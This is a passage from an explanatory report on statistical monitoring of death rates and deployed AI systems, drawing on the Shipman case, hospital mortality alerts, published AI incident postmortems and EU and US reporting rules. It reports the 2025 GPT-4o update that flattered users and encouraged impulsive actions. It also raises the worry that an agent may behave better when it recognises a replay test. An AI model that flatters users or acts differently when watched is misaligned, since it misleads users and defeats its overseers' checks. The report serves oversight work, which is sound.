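The researchers concluded that monitoring could at best catch a prolific killer after other safeguards had failed. By the time an alarm was likely, 30 or more patients might be dead. Repeated false alarms would make staff more likely to ignore a true one, and a confidential murder investigation could harm innocent doctors.

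The study gives stronger evidence that the charts miss murderers than that they raise too many false alarms. The Shewhart chart with 95% limits detected at least 82% of murderers who killed ten people a year at home, while flagging only 3% of practices. That is about 31 investigations, which a health service could probably manage. But the same chart might detect only 8% of those who killed five a year, and no chart in the study was reliable at that rate.

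### The case for monitoring anyway

Two public health researchers objected to this conclusion in a commentary published with the simulation. They compared monitoring to taking a patient's temperature after surgery, which nobody would stop doing just because it misses many infections. They also noted that 85% of Scottish practices had existed for at least ten years, so analysts could watch most practices for much longer than three years. Existing safeguards had missed some 200 murders, so catching a killer after 30 murders would be an improvement.

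The last point is persuasive, because other safeguards can fail too. Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after ‘devastating’ report on Lucy Letby hospital* (2026) reports that the Thirlwall Inquiry concluded that three babies might have survived if managers and doctors had acted on concerns about a nurse. A chart can trigger an alarm even when staff are reluctant to suspect a colleague, but someone still has to act on it.

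Death-rate monitoring may reveal a pattern in deaths that each seemed natural, but it works best alongside scrutiny of individual deaths, which may catch a single suspicious one. After the Shipman murders, reformers proposed medical examiners, independent senior doctors who review every death that a coroner does not investigate. They check the stated cause of death and refer concerns about care for further investigation (*Qualitative exploration of the Medical Examiner role in identifying problems*).

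The commentators mainly argued that monitoring should aim to improve care, not find murderers. That aim affects how to investigate an alarm. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* describes a "pyramid" of checks that starts with errors in the data and moves up towards the quality of care only if the earlier steps justify it. This order makes sense when most alarms come from bad data or unusual patients, and it avoids accusing people too early. But it would give a murderer time to destroy evidence, particularly if the investigation is open and asks for the doctor's cooperation. After an alarm about possible deliberate harm, investigators should secure the records before checking the innocent explanations.

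### What 860 hospital alerts turned out to mean

Hospitals have much more experience than family practices with death-rate alarms. Since 2007, Imperial College has run CUSUMs on 122 types of diagnosis and surgery at English hospital trusts, each of which manages one or more hospitals. Each chart compares deaths with the number expected given patients' age, other illnesses and similar factors. The threshold gives each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year.

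An early success came at Mid Staffordshire, the trust from Section 5, where alerts from Imperial helped trigger the investigation that revealed severe failings in emergency care. Jarman (2013) recounts that the government then sent reviewers to the 14 trusts with the highest death rates, and that they found problems at all of them. This suggests that high death rates are informative, but the review included no hospitals with low death rates, where inspectors might also have found problems.

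Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) followed the alerts more systematically in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*. The system generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 of them to trusts and withheld the rest, mostly because they repeated a recent alert or involved very few deaths. The median time from crossing the threshold to sending the letter was 15 weeks. The hospital regulator's cases then typically stayed open for another 23 weeks.

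The researchers examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had asked trusts to investigate 154 of these, with the following results:

| Finding | Share of 154 investigated alerts |
|---|---|
| Care could be improved | 69% |
| Problems with the coding of patients' records | 50% |
| Failings in care might have affected outcomes | 25% |
| Only unusual patients, or no improvement needed | 13% |

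The first two findings overlap, since trusts reported problems with both care and coding in 36% of cases. They identified improvements such as giving antibiotics sooner and calling senior doctors earlier. Coding problems can cause an alert by making patients look healthier than they were, which lowers the expected number of deaths. Coding can also have the opposite effect and make a hospital look better, as described in Section 7.

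The figure of 69% is weak evidence that the alerts pointed to bad hospitals. Trusts investigated themselves and knew that there had been an alarm, and nobody reviewed similar patients at hospitals without one. Cecil and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier reviews that judged about 5% of hospital deaths potentially avoidable. Suppose an ordinary hospital reviewed 24 deaths, which was the typical number of patients per investigation. Its chance of finding at least one avoidable death would be

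$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

"Care could be improved" is an easier standard to meet than "this death was avoidable", so reviewers at an average hospital might find a problem even more often. The 25% is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it also comes from the trusts' own judgement. Several of the researchers work at the unit that runs the alert system, though the team included two people from outside the unit and had an independent advisory committee.

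Action plans are also a poor measure of success. Trusts produced them in 58% of cases where they had not found that care needed improvement. Many of these plans may have concerned coding, but in 11 cases the trust had blamed neither care nor coding.

The files also suggest that repeated alerts receive less attention. The regulator pursued 79% of first alerts, but only 44% of alerts about a condition that had already triggered one at the same trust within a year, perhaps partly because it already had a case open. Trusts with repeated alerts were also less likely to report problems with care (52% compared with 75%). Some of these trusts may have had unusual patients every year, or they may have looked less carefully the second time.

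### Did the alerts save lives?

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018), a companion study, examined death rates after 172 alerts. It fitted one trend to the 12 months up to each alert and another to a later 14-month period, leaving out the nine months in between to give the trust time to respond. The model estimated that the risk of death, relative to what was expected, rose by 5% each month before the alert and was 61% lower after the nine-month gap.

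The average monthly counts show when the fall happened:

| Period | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before, first quarter | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Second quarter | 2.64 | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Third quarter | 3.00 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| Last quarter, ending with the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1–3 after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 4–6 | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Months 7–9 | 2.37 | 1.96 | 1.21 |
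| Months 10–12 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

The ratio fell by about 40% between the last quarter before the alert and the last quarter in the table. The model's estimate of 61% is larger, probably because it compares the later deaths with a continuation of the earlier rise. More importantly, about two-thirds of the excess had disappeared within three months, before the typical letter arrived, so the letters can't have caused that part of the fall.

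Chance probably explains some of the improvement after an alert. The last quarter before the alert had only about five more deaths than expected in each monitored group. As with the vaccine signals in Section 8, an alarm tends to follow a run of bad luck, so the next few months will usually look better even if the hospital changes nothing, an effect called *regression to the mean*. With 135 trusts, 122 types of patient and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce about 16 alerts a year, roughly 19% of the alerts in the period. Cecil and colleagues say the true share could be higher, because the calculation assumes that every trust has the same underlying death rate. They also left out repeat alerts, which were more likely to reflect lasting problems.

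Some hospitals may have acted before the letter came, because they monitored their own figures. Changes in coding after the alert are a less likely explanation, because recoding slightly raised the relative risk for the two conditions the researchers checked.

The study can't separate these explanations because it has no comparable group of trusts that crossed the threshold but received no letter. Delaying some letters at random would have provided one, though a regulator might reasonably refuse to delay warnings about patients' deaths. The operator of an AI system could more easily delay minor alarms at random, such as those for a small rise in complaints about the tone of the system's letters.

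### From doctors to AI agents

Pooling can hide a bad AI agent just as it hid a bad doctor. Suppose the retailer runs 20 differently configured refund agents, each handling 250 claims a day, and one agent's rate of wrongful denials rises from 2% to 4%. The overall rate rises only to 2.1%, so the first CUSUM from Section 4 would take about 29 days to raise an alarm. The same chart would take four to five days if run on that agent alone. Monitoring all 20 separately would produce 20 times as many false alarms, but raising each chart's threshold from 8 to 14 would cancel out the increase, and the charts would still detect the fault in about a week.

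Monitoring each agent requires knowing which agent was responsible for each outcome. The West Sussex doctors signed death certificates for only 110 of the 257 patients on their own lists who died, so a doctor's death rate partly reflected other people's work. The same difficulty arises when AI agents hand tasks to each other. Agents also change faster than medical practices, through updates and reassignments, which makes charts that restart with each change (Section 7) a bigger problem for them.

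The choice of outcome matters as much in monitoring AI as it did in the Shipman case. Murdoch helped choose outcomes for a hospital signal system, and looked for ones that are often caused by poor care but rarely by known medical conditions. For the refund agent, the outcome to track would be refunds wrongly denied to customers who had supplied every document. These would reveal more than all denials, just as deaths at home revealed more than all deaths among Shipman's patients.

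The most encouraging difference is volume, as in the comparison with surgeons in Section 1. A Scottish practice had about 59 deaths a year, while the refund agent makes that many wrongful denials in about 14 hours. The advantage disappears if the agent causes serious harm only a few times a year.

Investigators of AI systems can also have much better records. The reviewers in West Sussex could not judge a quarter of the deaths because the notes lacked enough detail. An operator can log every document an agent reads, every tool it uses and every message it sends, but must store the logs where neither the agent nor the staff responsible for it can alter them.

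The retailer's staff can also replay a decision by giving the same claim to the same version of the agent 100 times, whereas nobody can repeat Shipman's visit to a patient with a different doctor. If the agent wrongly denies the claim 90 times, the fault is systematic, but if it does so only twice, the original denial was probably a rare slip. Staff can then change one detail, such as the customer's language, and see whether the decisions change.

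Replays need the original model, instructions and data, and simulated versions of any tools that could send real payments or messages. An agent that recognises the replay as a test might behave better than it did originally. An exact copy of a real claim should be harder to recognise as a test than an invented one, but a series of correct decisions in replay would not be enough to clear an agent suspected of deliberate harm.

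## Rate monitoring of AI systems in practice

AI companies have much better records than the investigators in West Sussex had, but their published accounts rarely describe an outcome rate with a fixed alarm threshold. The best evidence of current practice comes from a US government study of practitioners' views and from companies' own explanations of faults. In most of the companies' explanations, users noticed the problem before it showed up on any chart.

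### What practitioners say is missing

Rao, Keller and colleagues collected these views for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

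| Category | What it checks | Possible measure for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of decisions that are wrongful denials |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Claims that time out |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | Customers who cannot understand a refusal |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | False claims that trick the agent into paying |
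| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusals that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the wider effects are good for people | Refunds lost by customers on low incomes |

Many of the gaps in the functionality category concern the problems discussed in Sections 2 to 6. Attendees asked how to establish a baseline and how far a system may depart from it before someone must act. They lacked reliable labelled data and struggled to detect drift. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Statisticians have worked on several of these problems for decades, and Rao and colleagues suggest that AI practitioners may be overlooking relevant methods from other fields.

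Other gaps have more to do with incentives. Attendees mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try to control it, and said that companies have little reason to report incidents. Incident reports can also miss a harm that affects thousands of people slightly and can't be seen in any single case.

The researchers drew this qualitative evidence from notes of what attendees said, so it shows what worries practitioners but not how many companies set alarm thresholds or how well those thresholds work.

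### Who holds the data

One organisation may hold the number of harmful outcomes and another the number of decisions. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes between the developer of a model, the host that runs it on its servers and the company that builds an application with it. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed. The table applies the paper's analysis to a business that rents its model.

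| Who | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or host | Volume of use, dates of model changes, some prompts and answers | What happened to the customer afterwards |
| Operator | Decisions, complaints and appeals | Details of the developer's changes, other operators' results |
| Regulator | Surveys, reports that companies must file | Number of decisions, most minor harms |
| Public | Personal experience, news, incident databases | Number of decisions |

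The retailer might see wrongful denials rise without knowing that the developer had changed the model that week, while the developer would know about the change but not the denials. If the developer announced every change and its customers reported their confirmed error counts, both could spot a fault that had a small effect on many businesses.

There are good reasons why this doesn't already happen. Conversations contain personal data, and usage figures for each industry could help competitors. Details of misuse could also teach others how to repeat it. If a model's weights are public, people can run it on their own hardware, so there may be no central record of its use.

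Other industries have dealt with some of these obstacles. Britain's statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it demand certain data from businesses. In *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Stein and Dunlop (2024) report that AI companies, by contrast, had declined to commit to voluntarily sharing information with public bodies. They also warn that governments could restrict political freedom by scanning people's conversations with AI.

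A regulator that wants outcome rates can avoid most of that danger by asking only for totals, such as decisions and confirmed errors for each version of a system. But an operator can manipulate totals in all the ways described in Section 7, so the regulator would still need the right to audit a random sample of decisions.

### Faults that users noticed first

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had first given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. The results looked good, as did those of its standard tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was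 slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users seemed to like the model.

The ratings were a poor check because the update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, and that agreeableness may be part of why the ratings were good. The refund agent in Section 7 that learned to write persuasive refusals would produce the same kind of misleading improvement.

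OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem in GPT‑4o within two days of completing the release, after looking at early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. The company doesn't say whether any particular rate had moved. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even this short delay exposed many people to the problem.

A different kind of failure affected Anthropic's Claude models that August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. This bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After engineers changed how they distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour.

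A fault this narrow is hard to detect in an average. Suppose 2% of answers are normally bad and the wrong servers raise this to 6%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would be 2.03%, and even with 16% affected, only 2.64%. But the affected requests were not spread evenly, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return to it for the rest of the conversation. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. A count of affected users would therefore have looked far more serious than a count of affected requests.

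Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints did increase, but in early August the company couldn't distinguish the increase from normal variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A CUSUM of complaints might have raised an alarm sooner, but Anthropic gives no daily counts to test this.

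Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from 2026. Complaints about the programming agent again looked like normal variation at first, and neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the faults. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a long break in a session, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had done things. The third, an instruction to keep messages short, had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

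The table shows how long each of these faults lasted before the main fix or reversal began. It leaves out the third bug of August 2025, which the company fixed on different dates for different models.

| Change | Introduced | Main fix began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sycophantic update | 25 April 2025 | 28 April | 3 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
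| Claude: stray characters and other corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: limits on message length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These times include diagnosis and repair as well as detection. Anthropic had also deliberately reduced reasoning in exchange for speed, and it reversed the change because users disliked it.

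These cases show that a company with plenty of data, skilled staff and regular evaluations can miss a fault for weeks. They do not show that internal monitoring usually fails, because companies are most likely to explain a fault publicly when many users have already complained about it. A fault that a chart catches in an hour may never become public.

### Where rates helped

Rates were more useful when OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's verbal habits. The investigation began after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the checks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

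The figures didn't seem alarming, and the company investigated further only when the habit grew in GPT-5.4. It then compared the rate across the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was therefore

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

times that of all other responses. This led researchers to the training reward for that personality, which tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures.

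People reported the problem first in this case, and the rates then confirmed their impression and showed where to look. The company could also count a behaviour nobody had anticipated by searching past responses for the word, whereas a doctor's surgery can't go back and count something it never recorded. The diagnosis came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already begun training and developed the same habit.

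Splitting the data also helped OpenAI's team for Codex, its programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that public complaints prompted an investigation, although the main product figures had shown no immediate sign of trouble. The team examined how the share of users who kept using Codex each hour varied with the hardware, software version and other details of their requests. The results gave some support to separate tests in which older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed that hardware. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

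The clearest case of an alarm letting engineers deal with a problem before customers complained comes from ordinary software. In October 2025, a change to the project-management program Jira slowed it down for some customers but barely affected the rest, so the overall figures hardly moved. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* describes how automated monitoring detected the slowdown at 20 of the company's largest customers and identified the change responsible. Response time is much easier to measure than the quality of an AI agent's judgement, but an AI company could also monitor its large customers separately.

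### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, according to a written plan. Providers are the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own names. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally gives them 15 days after learning of an incident, or ten if someone has died.

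Neither article specifies an outcome rate at which the provider must act. The provider decides what to measure under its plan, and the reporting duty depends on individual incidents. An AI system that assesses loan applications could wrongly refuse 2.4% of applicants instead of 2.0% without any single refusal counting as a serious incident. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action, but the Act doesn't prescribe a particular response, such as a shutdown.

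The EU has also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the new dates concern Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they apply only to systems that Chapter III classes as high-risk, so they will probably have little practical effect before the new dates. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

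Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. This duty has applied since August 2025 and has no numerical threshold either.

In the United States, AI software that counts as a medical device is subject to the general reporting rules for devices. A manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. These reports, too, are triggered by individual events. The FDA does emphasise statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance in its guidelines for medical software, according to Dolin and colleagues, but the guidelines are not binding, and few registered AI tools have a surveillance plan.

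The FDA's advance approval of software changes, described in Section 6, comes closest to a numerical rule. A manufacturer's plan includes criteria that each update must meet, but the manufacturer proposes them, and they determine whether it may release an update rather than when it must withdraw a product. Neither the EU nor the US rules link a measured rate to a stronger response the way the nuclear regulator's thresholds in Section 5 do.

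### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response is to check more cases. The retailer's staff could re-examine 200 random claims on the day of the alarm instead of waiting for the usual checks. The sample would contain about four wrongful denials if the rate were 2.0% and about five if it were 2.4%, so it could not confirm the rise. But staff might find that several errors involved photographed receipts, which would suggest a cause.

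*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends a diagram that groups the possible causes of an increase in errors by type. Its example is an AI system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. The system's errors might increase because the hospital is treating different patients, because new guidelines have changed how doctors treat them, or because a measuring device has changed. Each cause needs a different fix, so retraining the model would be a poor response to a faulty device.

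A stronger response is to have staff approve every denial before the customer receives it. With 500 denials a day and ten minutes for each, this would take about 83 hours of work a day. If staff catch 80% of the wrongful denials, the rate that customers experience falls from 2.4% to about 0.5%, although the agent is no better. The retailer therefore has to keep charting the agent's proposed decisions, or it may end the review too early.

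Restoring an earlier version is often the quickest way to fix a fault properly. OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's system prompt, late on the Sunday after the release, and began restoring the previous model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic reversed a suspect change for Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the bug in that model. This was sensible because reversing a minor change causes little disruption and so requires less proof than a shutdown.

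Reversal helps only if a recent change caused the fault. It won't help if customers have started buying furniture, or if every version of the agent has the same weakness. An apparent repair can also lead to a new fault. When Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, they exposed a different bug.

The retailer could also limit the agent to a small share of claims and give the rest to staff. Suppose a faulty agent wrongly denies 2.4% of claims instead of 2.0%. The excess typically reaches three standard deviations after about 11,000 decisions, by which time about 44 extra customers have lost refunds. This takes just over two days at 5,000 claims a day and 44 days at 250 a day, but the number of extra customers harmed is the same.

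Limiting the agent's volume reduces harm because some delays last just as long however many cases it handles. During the 30-day wait for appeals in Section 2, for example, the agent harms 600 customers at full volume but only 30 at one-twentieth of it. A limit also reduces the harm done during the days that engineers spend looking for the cause. This is a good reason to release updates gradually, as Anthropic now plans to do for changes that might make Claude Code less capable.

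A shutdown stops the agent from doing further harm, but someone else must do its work. If the retailer has dismissed its refund staff, customers may wait weeks for money they are owed. A hospital that switches off a warning system loses its correct warnings along with the false ones. An operator should therefore work out in advance how it would manage without the system, and for how long it could.

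### Automatic or discretionary action

Automatic action can help because people with an interest in continuing may ignore an alarm, as Cliq did (Section 7), and even well-meaning staff take time to meet and argue. But an automatic rule is no more reliable than the measure it uses. A rule that released any update with good user ratings and test results would still have released OpenAI's sycophantic update. In that case the testers' judgement was more reliable than the ratings and test results.

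The figures from Section 5 show when automatic action is worthwhile. Suppose a fault that raises the rate to 2.1% begins about once in 1,000 days, and the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 738. Roughly 42% of alarms are then real. If an automatic response starts three days earlier than a response that needs a meeting, it prevents 15 wrongful denials when the alarm is real, worth $1,500 at $100 each. The average saving per alarm is

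$$0.42 \times \$1{,}500 \approx \$640.$$

The retailer should therefore automate a response only if keeping it in place for those three extra days costs less than about $640. Pausing the release of an update would probably cost less than that, but closing the refund service would cost more. If an agent can injure people, an automatic shutdown prevents far more harm, so it could be worthwhile despite many false alarms. However, anyone who can file enough false complaints could trigger the automatic shutdown of a good service.

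A reasonable compromise is to start minor, reversible measures automatically and make stronger ones the default after a fixed time. The retailer might suspend the agent 48 hours after a serious alarm unless a named manager explains in writing why it should continue. Cliq broke a similar rule in its settlement, so someone outside the business has to check that the manager has written a credible explanation.

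Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe the same conflict of interest in hospitals. A company that sells an AI system can combine data from many hospitals, which makes faults easier to detect, but it would be monitoring its own product. A hospital that monitors the system itself is more independent but has less data. Feng and colleagues expect the two to share the work, and they want an independent body to monitor performance nationally. If performance declines substantially at several sites, the regulator should be able to suspend the system's licence.

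### Should digital health have a statistical standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring with stated error rates should be standard for AI in health care. They say clinicians now often check a model's average performance by hand and only occasionally, so patients may suffer before anyone notices a decline. As with the tolerance in Section 5, a hospital would decide in advance how large a decline to accept, and the test would raise an alarm only on strong evidence of a larger one. A second test would check the model's current performance against a fixed minimum.

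Suppose a model was 90% accurate before deployment and the hospital tolerates a fall of three percentage points, to 87%. If the model is now right for 85% of 400 patients, the test at the usual 5% level will not raise an alarm, because a model with 87% accuracy would score 85% or lower about 12% of the time. With 1,000 patients, the same 85% would raise an alarm, because that probability falls to about 3%.

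Stating the tolerance and error rate in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer to explain away a bad result and lets a regulator reproduce the decision. Some developers would prefer a model that keeps learning from new patients, so that it corrects any decline in its own performance. Dolin and colleagues reply that such a model needs a steady supply of correct diagnoses, may learn from random fluctuations, and changes so often that investigators can't easily establish which version made a mistake.

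The strongest practical objection is that a valid test can still be weak. In the example with 400 patients, the test would miss a fall in the model's true accuracy to 85% about two times in three. A small hospital might take a year to collect that many confirmed diagnoses. Waiting for a long-term outcome adds more delay, though Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a warning, such as survival after five days instead of 30.

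The guarantees also depend on assumptions that hospitals may not meet. The proposed tests assume that patients within each period are independent, and they do not correct for doctors who prevent the predicted outcome by acting on the prediction (Section 3). Statistics also cannot determine how large a decline patients should have to accept. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet cover generative AI, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next and may contain invented facts. A chatbot that advises patients would therefore not be covered.

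There is also little evidence that continuous monitoring improves care. In 2022 Feng and colleagues found very few studies that evaluated such methods on medical data, and most of those used simulations or a single private dataset. Requiring one particular test would therefore be premature. A regulator could still require every manufacturer to state the decline it will tolerate, how many patients it will check, and how likely it is to miss a larger decline.
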